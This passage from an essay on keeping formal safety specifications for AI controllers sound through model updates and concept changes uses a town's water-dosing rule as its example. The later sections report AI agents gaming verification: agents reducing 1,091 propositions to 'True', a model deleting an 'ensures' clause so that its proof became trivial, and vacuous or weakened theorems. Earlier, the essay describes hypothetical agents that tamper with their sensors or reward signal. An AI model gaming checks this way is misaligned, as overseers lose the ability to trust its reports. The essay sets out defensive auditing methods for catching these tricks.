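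Designers use the updates to prepare a set of candidate models. The system then repeats a loop:

1. It finds the actions that are safe under every remaining model.
2. It takes one of them and observes the result.
3. It drops every model that conflicts with the observation.

Fulton and Platzer state that dropping models "relaxes the monitoring condition". In one version, the system prefers actions that might rule out a model, because fewer models mean fewer restrictions. But each of these actions must be safe under every model still in the set, which limits the risk.

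They prove that the system never reaches an unsafe state if the initial set contains an accurate model. An accurate model never conflicts with what happens, so the loop never drops it, and every action must be safe according to it. Without an accurate model, the guarantee fails. The observations might eliminate every candidate, and then step 1 would allow every action, because no model would be left to rule any out. The town would need to treat an empty set as an alarm and switch to a backup controller. A single false reading from a faulty sensor could also break the guarantee by making the loop drop the accurate model.

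In their cruise-control experiment, a simulated car adjusted its speed to the car in front while an unknown factor, which changed at random between episodes, distorted its acceleration. Over 1,000 training episodes, the new method had 204 fewer crashes than their earlier single-model method. It also earned a higher total reward and had no safety violations. The candidate models included the true one, so the experiment does not show how the method performs when none of the candidates is correct.

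Fulton and Platzer's formal definition of these updates does not require the new formula to keep the old "safe" condition, and this gap matters for governance. Definition 1 requires only that the new proof prove the new formula, although they write in the introduction that an update preserves the original model's safety properties. Someone could replace "no tap above 4 mg/L" with "no tap above 5 mg/L", supply a valid proof, and satisfy the definition. Replacing "safe" with a statement that is always true would satisfy it too.

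This looks like an oversight in the wording, because the updates they describe are meant to revise the physics, the controller and the proof. But the safety theorem guarantees the "safe" condition as it appears in the accurate model's formula, so if an update has weakened that condition, the theorem guarantees only the weaker version.

An agreement that accepts any "verification-preserving" update should therefore also require that "safe" and the definitions of its terms stay identical to the ratified ones. A program can check this by comparing hashes, but the check wouldn't catch an edit that deletes the stuck valve from "plant" or adds "the valve is working" to "init". Either edit would make "safe" easier to prove without changing it.

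### Approving the update rule in advance

The parties can approve the rule that produces updates instead of reviewing each one. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a later paper also co-written by Platzer, proves such a rule safe once, before the system runs. It also excludes any figure that the system adjusts as it learns from the safety condition, which "cannot change over time as knowledge is gathered".

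One of their examples is a train that must stop before a given point, although the exact response of its brakes is unknown. An expert writes a controller that uses bounds on this response, and proves that it is safe whenever the true value lies within them. As the train takes measurements, it tightens the bounds and can brake later without a new proof. For instance, a train travelling at 30 metres per second that is guaranteed to slow by at least 0.5 metres per second each second must allow 900 metres to stop. If measurements raise the guaranteed figure to 0.75, it must allow only 600 metres.

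Measurements contain errors, so each tightening has a small chance of being wrong. The system subtracts that chance from a fixed "safety budget" and stops updating the bounds once the budget is used up. If the environment fits the expert's assumptions, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is no more than the original budget. Suppose the town set aside 0.2 per 10,000 for wrong updates and each weekly update used 0.02. The budget would last ten weeks, and the town would have to count that budget as part of the risk it had agreed to accept.

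The method also deals with selective evidence. The AI system may decide when to spend the budget and which measurements to combine, but it must do so without seeing their values. Feng and colleagues compare deciding after seeing the values to p-hacking, in which a researcher tries many analyses and reports the one that gives the desired result. The system also may not reuse an observation in a later step, because earlier results could have influenced which situation it is now in. The town could similarly choose the valves, dates and test methods before any inspection and then count every result, so that the engineer could no longer leave out the failed inspection.

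In four simulated case studies, systems with this protection never crashed. Without any protection, an aircraft-avoidance system crashed an average of 987 times during training. Shields that kept their initial, cautious knowledge and never updated it also prevented crashes, but performed worse in every case. A robot that had to find a bridge across a river at night scored 4.2 on average with updates. Without them, it never learned to cross, so it averaged −5.0. These results support the objection that a model that is never updated can be needlessly restrictive.

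However, this update rule can only relax the restrictions. It replaces a bound on an unknown constant only with a tighter one, which lets the system do more. If the constant itself changes, the old bound stays in force and may permit dangerous actions. In the experiments with varying environments, the system therefore discards its bounds at the start of each episode. After replacing a water main, the town would likewise have to return to the widest range that the parties had approved.

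An update rule must also specify how to treat uncertainty. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, estimate an interval for each probability and narrow it as data arrive. If an action's risk lies between 10 and 30 per cent and the limit is 20, a robust reading uses 30 and blocks the action, while an optimistic reading uses 10 and permits it. Switching from the robust reading to the optimistic one weakens the rule without any new evidence. The method assumes the designers already know every outcome that can follow each action. It keeps each outcome's probability above zero, so data could make the stuck valve seem rarer but couldn't delete it from the model.

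Without such knowledge, a proof about the update rule may be worth little. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) concludes in its review of related work that adaptive methods can provide provable safety if there are formal guarantees of the model's accuracy.

Learned predicates need a different kind of rule, because retraining changes many weights at once. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) proposes certifying a region of weights in advance. Every network in the region meets a stated requirement on an earlier task, and if a later update falls outside the region, a program moves it back in. The town could require every network in the region to classify short, strong doses to infants as harmful. The certificate would cover only requirements that somebody had written down.

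*Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) calls instead for new verification after each update, because a single update can change an algorithm significantly. This takes more work, but it suits changes that nobody foresaw. Approving the rule in advance is more practical for routine changes, such as a new weekly breakdown rate within an agreed range. A new list of ways the valve can fail should get its own review. Evidence that machines could carry out such reviews alone is thin. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, finds little direct evidence on automatically re-certifying world models that change continuously, and it warns that "successful adaptation is not evidence that safety survived the update".

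Some researchers would let an AI system revise the specification as well. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, describes a delivery robot that finds a corridor blocked. A language model rewrites the affected part of the specification, generates a new world model to match and submits it to a verifier. The verifier can check the new model and specification against each other, but not whether the people who approved the original specification would accept the new one. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) offers a more controlled alternative, in which designers declare all possible specifications beforehand and the system switches between them as it discovers obstacles. The parties could then approve the whole set before the system runs.

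### Tightening at once and relaxing after review

The parties could let a new model forbid plans immediately but make it wait for a review before it permits any. Until the review ends, a plan would have to pass under both the ratified model and the new one:

interim permitted set = Perm(S, M, D) ∩ Perm(S, M′, D′).

If the baseline permits plans A and B and the new model permits plans A and C, the town can use only plan A in the meantime. The interim set never contains a plan that the baseline forbade, and the town can respond to the new warning about plan B the same day.

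Running the two models side by side also produces evidence for the review. Software companies often test updates in "shadow" mode, where the new version processes real inputs but its outputs have no effect. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends such staged releases, with criteria for accepting or reversing an update fixed in advance. Both of the town's models could predict next week's readings at every tap, and the engineers could compare their errors. A more accurate model should have smaller errors overall, including where it predicts stronger water than the old one. The comparison would provide little evidence about rare events such as a stuck valve, so those need separate tests.

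The most serious argument against treating loosening and tightening differently is that tightening isn't always safe. The town's sentence limits overdoses but doesn't cover germs. If bacteria appear at the far end of the network, the safest response may be a stronger dose that only the new model permits, and waiting 30 days for a review could make people ill. The interim set could also be empty. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that an operator can't simply switch off the controller of a moving car, and the same is true of a water supply.

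Random errors in the estimates can also make the town forbid a plan unnecessarily. Suppose plan B's real risk is always 0.8, which is below the limit, but each weekly estimate is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.1. If the town forbids plan B after every high estimate and restores it only after four low ones in a row, the plan will be available in only about one week out of 16. Averaging the estimates over several months would mostly solve this, but the town would respond more slowly to real danger.

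Brorholt and colleagues note that an overly cautious shield may block the actions that would provide the data needed to refine it, which can keep people from discovering that the caution is unnecessary. The town could inspect valves without running plan C, but it might have to run higher flows to learn how water mixes at them.

Changing the model at once for bad news but delaying changes for good news is also arguably dishonest, because the model then no longer gives the engineers' best estimate. On this view, the parties should keep the model as accurate as they can and express their caution openly, for example by lowering the limit from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, so that everyone can see the extra margin and vote on it. But a lower limit is a poor defence against someone who selects data or deletes failures, because the same methods can bring a plan's estimated risk below any limit. Reviewing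 relaxations also counteracts the drift that arises when engineers look for faults in the model mainly when it blocks a plan they want.

The asymmetry therefore makes most sense where a safe fallback exists and delay mainly costs money. The survey of agentic AI acknowledges that stricter checks delay useful updates, and suggests applying them to high-impact tools and using lighter checks for assistants that can only read data. For the town, the parties should add a minimum level of disinfectant to the specification, so that the verifier checks for too little as well as too much. They should also choose a fallback plan in case no plan is permitted under both models.

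Urgent relaxations could have an expiry date. Dalrymple and colleagues propose deploying an AI system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or move to a safe mode. The town could permit plan C for 30 days based on the new model and require a full review before any extension. If the plan's real risk turned out to be 6.0 per 10,000, the town would have run that risk for one month. Under a permanent approval, the same risk would add up to about a 7 per cent chance of an accident over ten years.

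## Carrying a specification over to a new set of concepts

Comparing permitted sets works only if the new model still contains the things that the specification refers to. Suppose the water company replaces its model with one built from billing records. The new model has the same pipes and pump, but it divides people into account holders, household members and visitors, with no "resident" category. The verifier can't compute the probability that a resident receives a harmful dose until somebody decides which of the new categories count as residents, so there is no new permitted set to compare with the old one until then.

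Poorly designed software can hide this gap by treating "resident" as an empty category. The statement "some resident receives a harmful dose" is then false in every possible future, so every plan has a computed risk of zero and passes. Better software would stop and report an error.

### Ontological crises

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this kind of problem an ontological crisis. An agent has a goal stated in terms of its model of the world, then adopts a better model in which the goal may have no clear meaning. In one of his examples, an agent has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its model defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model that doesn't refer to atoms, the goal no longer specifies what to keep constant.

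The LessWrong wiki's entry on *ontology identification* describes a hypothetical agent built to make as much diamond as possible. Its builders define diamond as carbon atoms each bonded to four others, but they know nothing about atomic nuclei, and the agent can only consider universes made of indivisible atoms. When it sees evidence of nuclei, it concludes that a giant computer made of indivisible atoms is simulating them. It then tries to make diamonds in the imagined universe outside the computer and ignores the carbon around it. According to the entry, real systems will probably run into this problem long before they discover new physics, because they will find more efficient ways to represent familiar things. The town's switch to billing records is an ordinary change of this kind.

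De Blanc's solution is to keep the old goal and translate new states into old ones. A map φ takes a new state y and gives the probability that it corresponds to each old state x. If U(x) is the value of an old state, the value of a new state is the average

U′(y) = Σ φ(x | y) × U(x), summed over all old states x.

To find φ, a program searches for two maps between the models, one in each direction, that let each model simulate the other. Translating a state into the other model, taking an action there and translating the result back should give nearly the same prediction as taking the action in the original model. The maps should also preserve what the agent expects to see.

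De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. The agent then learns that the corridor has five squares. The best of ten searches gave this translation:

| New square | Corresponding old square |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
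| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with probabilities of about one half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The new right end gets the full value of the old one and the other squares get none, so the agent still goes where its designers would want.

De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It applies only to models with a finite number of states and takes too much computing for large ones. Different searches also ended at different translations. The method assumes that the agent's sensors and controls stay the same, and it does not specify how to handle continuous quantities or time steps of different lengths. The town could face all of these difficulties. Safety rules face a further problem because the method, by design, uses only the structure of the two models and not the names of their states. If visitors and account holders behave alike in the model, its structure does not show which of them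 the parties meant to protect.

### Goals that would not need translating

An agent's goal could instead refer only to its percepts, the inputs it receives from its sensors. The possible inputs stay the same when the model changes, so there is nothing to translate. AIXI, a theoretical agent designed by Marcus Hutter, has a goal of this kind, which is always to maximise a reward signal. De Blanc rejects this approach because builders want an agent to change its surroundings, and the agent might manipulate the signal, which is only a proxy for those changes. The wiki entry makes the same point with an agent that wants to see pictures of diamonds and could take control of its webcam to show itself some.

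A limit on the town's sensor readings would still apply after the switch to billing records. But an AI system that controlled enough valves could obey the limit by sending weak water past the sensors while sending strong water to people's homes.

Another option is to define the rule in terms of fundamental physics, which changes less often than billing systems, although no law of physics defines a resident. Dalrymple and colleagues consider current physical theories completely accurate in certain domains, but they add that even a perfect model of physical dynamics wouldn't show whether a molecule is toxic to humans, since this also depends on facts about human cells. The wiki entry expresses more doubt that physics offers a stable vocabulary, because people have known about quantum fields for less than a century.

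### A cautious translation rule

Averaging suits a goal better than a prohibition. Suppose a rule forbade the agent to enter the third square of the old corridor because it had a hole in the floor. New square 3 has about an even chance of corresponding to that square, so averaging would make it half forbidden, while a cautious method would forbid it completely.

To state the rule generally, let F be the set of forbidden old states. Let R be a list of pairs (x, y) in which the old state x and the new state y may describe the same situation. The rule forbids a new state y if either of these conditions holds:

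- R pairs y with at least one state in F.
- R pairs y with no old state at all. In this case y stays forbidden until the parties decide what to do about it.

R is complete if it contains every pair that could describe the same situation. With a complete R, the translation can't permit a situation that the old rule forbade:

1. Suppose the rule permits y, and x is an old state describing the same situation. Since R is complete, it contains (x, y).
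2. If x were in F, the rule would forbid y. So x was permitted.

*Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers* (2015) uses a similar condition to design controllers with simplified models. A sequence of states in the simplified model is acceptable only if every related sequence in the detailed model is acceptable. If the relation also links the two models' behaviour correctly, a controller that meets the translated requirement can be converted into one that meets the original. Every state in the detailed model must have at least one counterpart in the simplified model. Otherwise the simplified model could leave out an accident that the original requirement covered.

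The town's rule limits a probability, so it needs one more step. Imagine drawing a possible future at random and describing it in both models. If each model's probabilities come out right and every pair of descriptions is in R, then

P(old description is in F) ≤ P(new description is in R(F)),

where R(F) contains every new state that R pairs with a forbidden old state. Whenever the old description is forbidden, the new one is too, so the new probability can't be smaller. *Probabilistic Couplings for Probabilistic Reasoning* (2017) gives the general theorem. A plan that stays within 1 in 10,000 under the translated rule therefore also stayed within it under the old one.

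This inequality requires both models to give each future the same probability. If the dosing valve is also less likely to stick in the billing model, a plan's risk may fall for that reason alone. The town should therefore translate the rule first, using the old probabilities, and consider evidence about the valve separately.

Leaving a pair out of R can loosen the rule. If somebody deletes the pair linking old square 3 to new square 3, the agent may walk into the middle of the corridor, where the hole might be. But including every conceivable pair is impractical. De Blanc's search also produced a map from old squares to new ones, which gives old square 3 a 0.1 per cent chance of being new square 1, at the far left. This is probably an artefact of the search, but taken literally, it would make the cautious rule forbid the left end too. Somebody has to choose a cut-off, and a cut-off that removes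 false matches may also remove a real one.

R must also allow for faulty measurements. *Feedback Refinement Relations* gives an example with four states, two of which a sensor can confuse. A controller can get stuck in one of those two states and never reach its target if its designers treat the sensor errors as changes in the system. If the town's records sometimes list a household member as a visitor, R has to include that possibility.

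### Translating "resident"

In the ratified baseline, a resident is anyone who lives in an occupied home, including homes on private branch pipes. In the new model, an account holder pays a water bill, a household member is anyone else registered at a home, and a visitor is any other person who drinks the water. Some visitors are lodgers who have lived in the town for months without registering. Others are guests in holiday cottages, which the old register of occupied homes left out. The new model puts lodgers and guests in the same category, so a complete R has to pair residents with all three categories.

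Suppose both models agree about the pipes and the chances of every accident. The two translations then give these risks per 10,000:

| Plan | Baseline: residents | All three categories | Account holders only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2, permitted | 0.3, permitted | 0.1, permitted |
| B | 0.8, permitted | 1.1, forbidden | 0.3, permitted |
| C | 6.0, forbidden | 6.4, forbidden | 0.6, permitted |

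The account-holder translation permits plan C mainly because it leaves out accidents that harm only people on private branches, which make up 5.3 of the plan's risk. Each landowner holds a single account for all the homes on a branch and lives elsewhere, so these accidents harm no account holder. The translation also leaves out 0.1 of the risk, from accidents elsewhere that harm only people without an account, for instance while the account holder is at work. The translation that covers all three categories still forbids plan C, but it also forbids plan B because it counts accidents that affect only holiday guests.

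Either model can run the pump commands in all three plans, so a reviewer can compare the plans' risks once somebody has chosen a translation. If the models agree about accidents, a complete R can't lower any plan's risk. The fall from 6.0 to 0.6 therefore proves that the account-holder translation left something out. But R can be incomplete even if no plan's risk falls. A translation that omitted only visitors might give all three plans their baseline risks, because most lodgers share a tap with a registered household. It would still permit a plan that overdosed only a hostel full of unregistered lodgers.

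Automatic checks can miss the same error. Delgrange proposes agents that keep measuring the margin by which they satisfy their specification as their world model changes. If the margin becomes too small, the verifier can call for more data or a better model. But the account-holder translation moves plan C from 5.0 above the limit to 0.4 below it, so the measured margin improves and doesn't trigger a check. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) finds a related gap in existing methods for robots. Those methods' guarantees don't by themselves establish that people will stay protected when the context, the history of events and the conditions for recovery all change together.

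### Applying the agreement or making a new choice

Some translations only apply what the parties already agreed. Lodgers lived in occupied homes, so the old definition covered them, and an engineer who includes them under "visitors" is following it. If the company later adds a field to its records that separates lodgers from holiday guests, removing the guests would also apply the agreement, because it would restore the old rule. Plan B would then be permitted again.

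Other cases are new. Suppose the company starts sending tankers of the town's water to a neighbouring village that the old model didn't include. The villagers don't live in the town, so reading "resident" literally would leave them unprotected, but the parties had no reason to consider them when they wrote the word. States with a loaded tanker have no counterpart in the old model, so the cautious rule keeps them forbidden until the parties decide. As a practical test, the parties have a choice to make if people who accept the old definitions and agree on all the facts could still reasonably disagree about the translation.

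The Alignment Forum post *implications of automated ontology identification* describes such a choice at a paragliding event. The organisers distinguished licensed pilots from unlicensed ones, and each pilot was clearly one or the other until a very experienced pilot arrived from another country without a local licence. The organisers could have fitted this pilot into their system in several sensible ways, and they chose one based on their goals.

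The wiki entry similarly argues that redefining a term after a change of model "decides a value-laden question". An agent that learns about nuclei must decide whether carbon-14, which has two extra neutrons, counts as carbon for making diamonds. Whether a chimpanzee is a person is a harder question of the same kind. People may know exactly which brain structures and abilities chimpanzees share with humans and still disagree about how much weight to give those similarities.

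According to the Alignment Forum post, a program probably couldn't recognise such cases and stop without a great deal of information about human values. In the post's example, surgery turns a dog into its exact mirror image, down to its molecules. The dog's organs would work, but it would starve because it couldn't digest any food on Earth. Turning a diamond into its mirror image would make no difference to its owner. A program would need information about what people want from dogs and diamonds to determine why the same operation is fatal for the dog but harmless for the diamond.

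A commenter on the post replies that a program could return "ambiguous" instead of settling every case, and a planner could then choose only plans whose outcomes are clearly acceptable. The cautious rule works this way, but somebody still has to judge whether R should pair the mirror-image dog with the old state "healthy dog".

Some concepts are more likely than others to survive a change of model. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong says that some concepts have one clear extension to new situations and others have several. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions that guarantee a concept in an old model will translate into a new one that makes the same predictions about a pair of observations. Both models must explain everything the observations have in common, and either observation alone must be enough to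 work out the old concept's value. Temperature is the paper's standard example. Two distant regions of a gas at equilibrium have the same temperature, but their details are otherwise unrelated.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no weaker condition gives this guarantee. A new model could use the first observation as its concept, so the old concept has to be recoverable from that observation alone. The concentration of disinfectant in a well-mixed tank roughly meets the conditions, since it can be measured from a sample taken at either end. "Resident" doesn't meet them, because you can't tell from a person's water use whether they live in the town or are on a long visit. The parties should therefore expect to make more decisions about "resident" than about "4 milligrams per litre". Wentworth and Lorell note that concepts meeting their conditions don't always exist, and their guarantee doesn't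 cover observations on which the models disagree.

Asking the parties can raise the same problem again. The wiki entry points out that an agent told to consult its programmers may no longer be able to identify them in its new model. If every resident of the town has a vote on amendments, redefining "resident" as "account holder" would take away the tenants' vote on whether the rule should protect them. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) suggests an approach that avoids this, in which the people already counted as human decide by consensus which new beings to include. In the town, everyone who was a resident under the old definition would vote on the new one. They should judge it by what the old rule protected, much as an agent can judge the effects of changing its goals by its current goals. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues,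 2016) proves that an agent that foresees those effects and judges them this way keeps its goals.

### The cost of caution

The cautious rule can forbid much more than the parties intended. In the corridor, it forbids two squares out of five, up from one out of four. In the town, it rules out plan B, even though that plan is no more dangerous to residents than before.

The rule is most restrictive when the new model is much coarser. Suppose the town applies it to a model that tracks only daily average concentrations. A day with one hour at 4 mg/L and no disinfectant for the other 23 has an average of about 0.17 mg/L, so a day with any higher average could include a harmful hour. The rule would forbid all such days, but the far end of the network needs 0.5 mg/L, so no workable plan could pass. Engineers might be able to prove that the tanks smooth out such extreme swings, which would justify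 removing some pairs from R. Otherwise the town would have to keep the hourly model.

Repeated translations make the problem worse. Suppose a series of new models sort water into bands of concentration, alternating between bands 1.5 and 2 mg/L wide. Each time, the cautious rule forbids any band that overlaps a forbidden part of the previous model:

| Translation | Width of bands, mg/L | Highest permitted concentration, translating from the previous model | Highest permitted concentration, translating from the baseline |
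|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | Exact values | 4 | 4 |
| First | 1.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Second | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Third | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Fourth | 2 | 0 | 4 |

In the first translation, the band from 3 to 4.5 contains some forbidden water, so the rule forbids the whole band. The second model's band from 2 to 4 contains no water above the original limit, but the rule forbids it too because it overlaps the first band. By the fourth translation, the town can't add any disinfectant. Translating directly from the baseline each time avoids this build-up, and the limit never falls below 3 mg/L.

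To carry a specification over to new concepts, the parties have to keep the old model and definitions usable and retain people who understand how they relate to the newest ones. This becomes harder as the old and new concepts diverge. Eventually it may be easier to write a new specification in the new model's terms and ratify it as a new baseline.

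## Checking definitions and proofs written by AI agents

If the parties write a new specification, AI agents will probably draft much of it, along with the world model and the proofs. Agents already produce formal work faster than people can read it. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of coding agents a research topic and told them to make progress. Within weeks the agents had written so many notes, draft papers and formal proofs that the two researchers expected to need months to review everything. In November 2026, according to *ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026), Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, developed with the AI model Claude, that is about 17.4 million lines long.

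Nobody has to read all those lines to know that the reasoning is valid. The proof is written in Lean, a programming language for definitions, theorems and proofs, and a small program called Lean's kernel checks every step. But *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) points out that the kernel certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement means what people intended. The town could hold a valid proof that no resident receives a harmful dose even though "harmful" is defined wrongly or the proof's assumptions can never all be true.

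### Two ways a valid proof can mislead

Here is a definition of "harmful" that looks right but differs from the intended one:

```
def concentration (mg litres : ℕ) := mg / litres
def Harmful (mg litres : ℕ) := concentration mg litres > 4
theorem tank_is_safe : ¬ Harmful 4900 1000 := by simp [Harmful, concentration]
```

ℕ means the whole numbers from zero up, and Lean rounds down when it divides them. So 4,900 milligrams in 1,000 litres comes out as 4 mg/L instead of 4.9, and Lean accepts the proof that the water is not harmful. The definition still contains the figure 4, but the effective threshold has risen from 4 to 5 mg/L, which is enough to permit plan C.

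An AI agent made the same mistake in a session that Mickus and Petkevičius studied. It wrote 12 to the power of 1/7, which is about 1.43, but Lean evaluated 1/7 as whole-number division, which gives 0, and returned 12⁰ = 1. Lean also returns default values for undefined operations, such as 0 for any number divided by 0. If the town's model divides the dosing rate by the flow, it would compute a concentration of zero on a night when nobody draws water, while the pump kept running.

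A vacuous proof is one whose assumptions can never all hold, so that it applies to no case at all:

```
theorem plan_is_safe (c risk : ℝ)
    (enough : c ≥ 5) (not_too_much : c ≤ 4) :
    risk < 1 := by linarith
```

Here c is the concentration leaving the works. One assumption puts it at at least 5 mg/L, to keep germs down at the far end of the network, and the other puts it at no more than 4 mg/L, to prevent overdoses. Each looks sensible alone, but no number satisfies both. Anything follows from a contradiction, so "linarith", a built-in procedure for inequalities, proves that the risk is below 1 per 10,000. It would also prove "risk < 0". The theorem also doesn't connect the risk to a particular plan.

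### What audits found

*CompCert4Lean* (2026) shows that agents' work can pass every automatic check and still be badly wrong. In the project it describes, agents spent six weeks translating a verified C compiler into Lean. The first audit of the whole project found that agents had reduced 1,091 propositions to "True", which needs no real proof. The main build file also imported none of the translated modules, so a successful build of the "whole project" had compiled only that file. The team restored the missing statements before relying on any later check.

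Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five collections of Lean problems that developers use to measure AI provers, along with modified copies in circulation, about 10,000 problems in total. Their programs reported 4,833 suspected faults. For 398 of these, Lean confirmed that the statement was impossible to prove or was vacuous. One problem was vacuous because it assumed that no smaller number was a period of a sequence, although Lean could easily prove that one was. The other reports are warnings, such as a division with no guarantee that the divisor isn't zero, and some will be false alarms. The totals also count a fault once for every copy it appears in.

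People make such mistakes too. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) covers 50 theorems that people translated into Lean and reviewed by hand. AI models then found mistakes in 11 of the translations. In seven other cases, the published theorem was false as stated because the paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. Human review is therefore a weak safeguard on its own.

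In a case study by Ilin and Nugent (2026), *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*, the agent's own definitions were the weakest part of its work. Ilin and Nugent stated a theorem from algebraic geometry in Lean, using only definitions from Lean's main library, Mathlib, and had an agent prove it. The agent finished the proof in nine working days and wrote 62 definitions of its own to do so. An expert judged that only one of the 62 was done properly. Two weeks of revision in response to the review did not noticeably improve them.

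The expert complained that some definitions were too narrow, badly named or redundant, but these flaws did not make the theorem false or change its meaning. The agent had defined essentially the same object twice under different names. Such redundancy would matter more in a safety specification. If the town's files contained two definitions of "resident", an engineer could correct one and leave the other in use.

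Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, report a vacuous theorem that was much harder to spot than the three-line one. An online mathematical handbook from NIST, the US standards institute, gives a formula for the zeros of the Fresnel integral, the points where that function equals zero. The handbook lists the zeros by their distance from the origin, but an agent's Lean version assumed a list ordered by their real part, or horizontal coordinate. No such list can exist, because some zeros have real parts as close to 0 as one likes, so whichever zero comes first, another should have come before it. Lean accepted the proof, and every AI judge in the experiment accepted the statement as a faithful translation.

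Smaller audits have found higher error rates, but they are weak evidence of how common the problem is. In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), the first author checked seven successful AI formalisations and found three unfaithful, including one in which the model had trivialised both the event and the probability measure. The town's rule also depends on an event and a probability measure. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) estimates, from 45 examples checked by one annotator, that only about 43 per cent of the statements its system proved were faithful. In one case, a problem whose answer was 129 became the claim that some number is greater than 125 and equal to 129.

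### Catching what the agent changed

An agent that can't find a proof may change what it has to prove. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) describes models doing this in Verus, a verification tool in which a function's "requires" clause lists what it may assume and its "ensures" clause lists what it must guarantee. The most common trick was to edit the specification. One model deleted the word "ensures", so the guarantees joined the list of assumptions above them and the proof became trivial.

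The paper's remedy is to compare syntax trees, which represent a program's grammatical structure:

1. Before the agent starts, a program parses each function's specification into a tree and computes a hash of it.
2. It does the same with the agent's finished version.
3. It rejects the work if the hashes differ or a function has disappeared.

This comparison ignores spacing and lets the agent add proof steps, unlike the hash of the whole file that the parties would use to fix the baseline. *DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) extends the idea to the program being verified. Its tool removes the annotations the model added and requires the rest to match the original. It would catch a model that changed a starting value from `a + 1` to `a` to make its proof succeed. For the town, it would stop an agent from changing how the pump controller works to make it easier to verify.

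A tree comparison catches any edit to the 4 mg/L threshold if it covers the definitions as well as the sentence that uses them. It can't catch a mistake that was there from the start, such as the rounding in the definition of concentration. It also misses changes in a library that the specification uses, unless the parties pin the library's version too.

The next step is to list the assumptions that the agent added. Verus has several keywords that make it accept a claim without proof, including "assume" and "admit". The same paper's checker rejects any of these keywords that were not in the original. Lean has a command that prints every axiom a theorem depends on. Someone should read this list even when the build succeeds, since the kernel accepts axioms without proof.

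However, the list of axioms leaves out assumptions written into the theorem itself. The vacuous theorem about the town's plan uses no unusual axiom, because "enough" and "not_too_much" are assumptions in its statement. Mickus and Petkevičius give an example from school algebra, a well-known inequality that holds for all non-negative numbers a and b. An agent might add the assumptions a ≥ 1 and b ≥ 1, and the weaker theorem would still compile and show only normal axioms. The town therefore also needs a list of each theorem's assumptions.

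### Testing for vacuous proofs

Mei and Douglas test a finished proof by replacing its conclusion with an arbitrary placeholder. If the proof still compiles, it never used the conclusion, most likely because its assumptions contradict each other. This test exposed the handbook theorem and would expose the town's. It can miss a contradiction if the proof rearranges the conclusion before using it, because that proof no longer compiles after the swap. The test also raises false alarms. On one set of graduate-level problems, the vacuity checks flagged 23 statements, 10 of which were sound.

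A verifier can also test whether the assumptions are contradictory by trying to prove "false" from them. If it finds no proof, there may still be a contradiction that was too hard to find.

Requiring an example is safer. Whoever submits the proof would supply a specific dosing plan and state of the pipes that satisfy every assumption, and a program would confirm by calculation that they do. An example shows that the assumptions don't contradict each other, but they may still be too narrow. A proof that assumes a flow of at least 1,000 litres a minute has plenty of examples but doesn't cover a quiet night when the flow drops to 500.

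### Certificates of specification strength

A specification can also be so loose that a wrong program satisfies it. Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, test for this in Dafny, a language in which each method (a named piece of a program) carries its own specification. For an input x, let

A(x) = all outputs that the specification accepts for x.

They call a specification strong if A(x) contains exactly one output for every allowed input, and weak if it contains more than one for some input.

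To prove that a specification is too weak, their tool makes small changes to the program, such as adding 1 to a result or returning 0, and keeps the versions that still pass verification. It then looks for an input on which the original and a changed version disagree. One method was supposed to calculate how many rungs to add to a ladder, but its specification required only a non-negative answer. With a single rung at height 463 and steps of at most 1, the original returned 462, but a version that always returned 0 also passed verification.

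To certify strength, the tool writes a program that calls the method twice with the same input. The verifier may use only the specification to reason about the two results. If it can prove that they are equal, the specification allows only one result for each input. In both cases, anyone can recheck the certificate without trusting the tool that produced it.

Silva and colleagues obtained certificates for 3,910 verified methods from two benchmarks, and 3,323 of the specifications (85 per cent) were weak. One benchmark labelled each specification according to how an AI model had generated it, and 252 of 359 single-method specifications labelled strong were weak. The benchmarks consist of short exercises, so the rate for industrial software may differ.

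The town shouldn't apply this test to its agreed sentence, which is meant to allow many dosing plans. The test suits parts that should have only one answer, such as the function that computes the concentration at a tap. If that function's specification required only a non-negative number, an agent could return 0 for every tap and every plan would pass. But a specification that allows only one answer can still be the wrong one. "Harmful means more than 5 mg/L", for example, gives exactly one verdict on every dose. Silva and colleagues found a specification that allowed only one behaviour, which was not the one the task described.

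### Reading the formal text back

To check meaning, someone has to compare the formal text with what people intended, and few residents or toxicologists read Lean. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prove2Me*, a platform on which people and agents formalise mathematics together, deal with this by having an agent translate the code back:

1. An independent agent receives the Lean statement and the definitions it depends on, but not the original text.
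2. It writes out in ordinary mathematical language what the code literally says, including every condition.
3. A person compares this read-back with the original.

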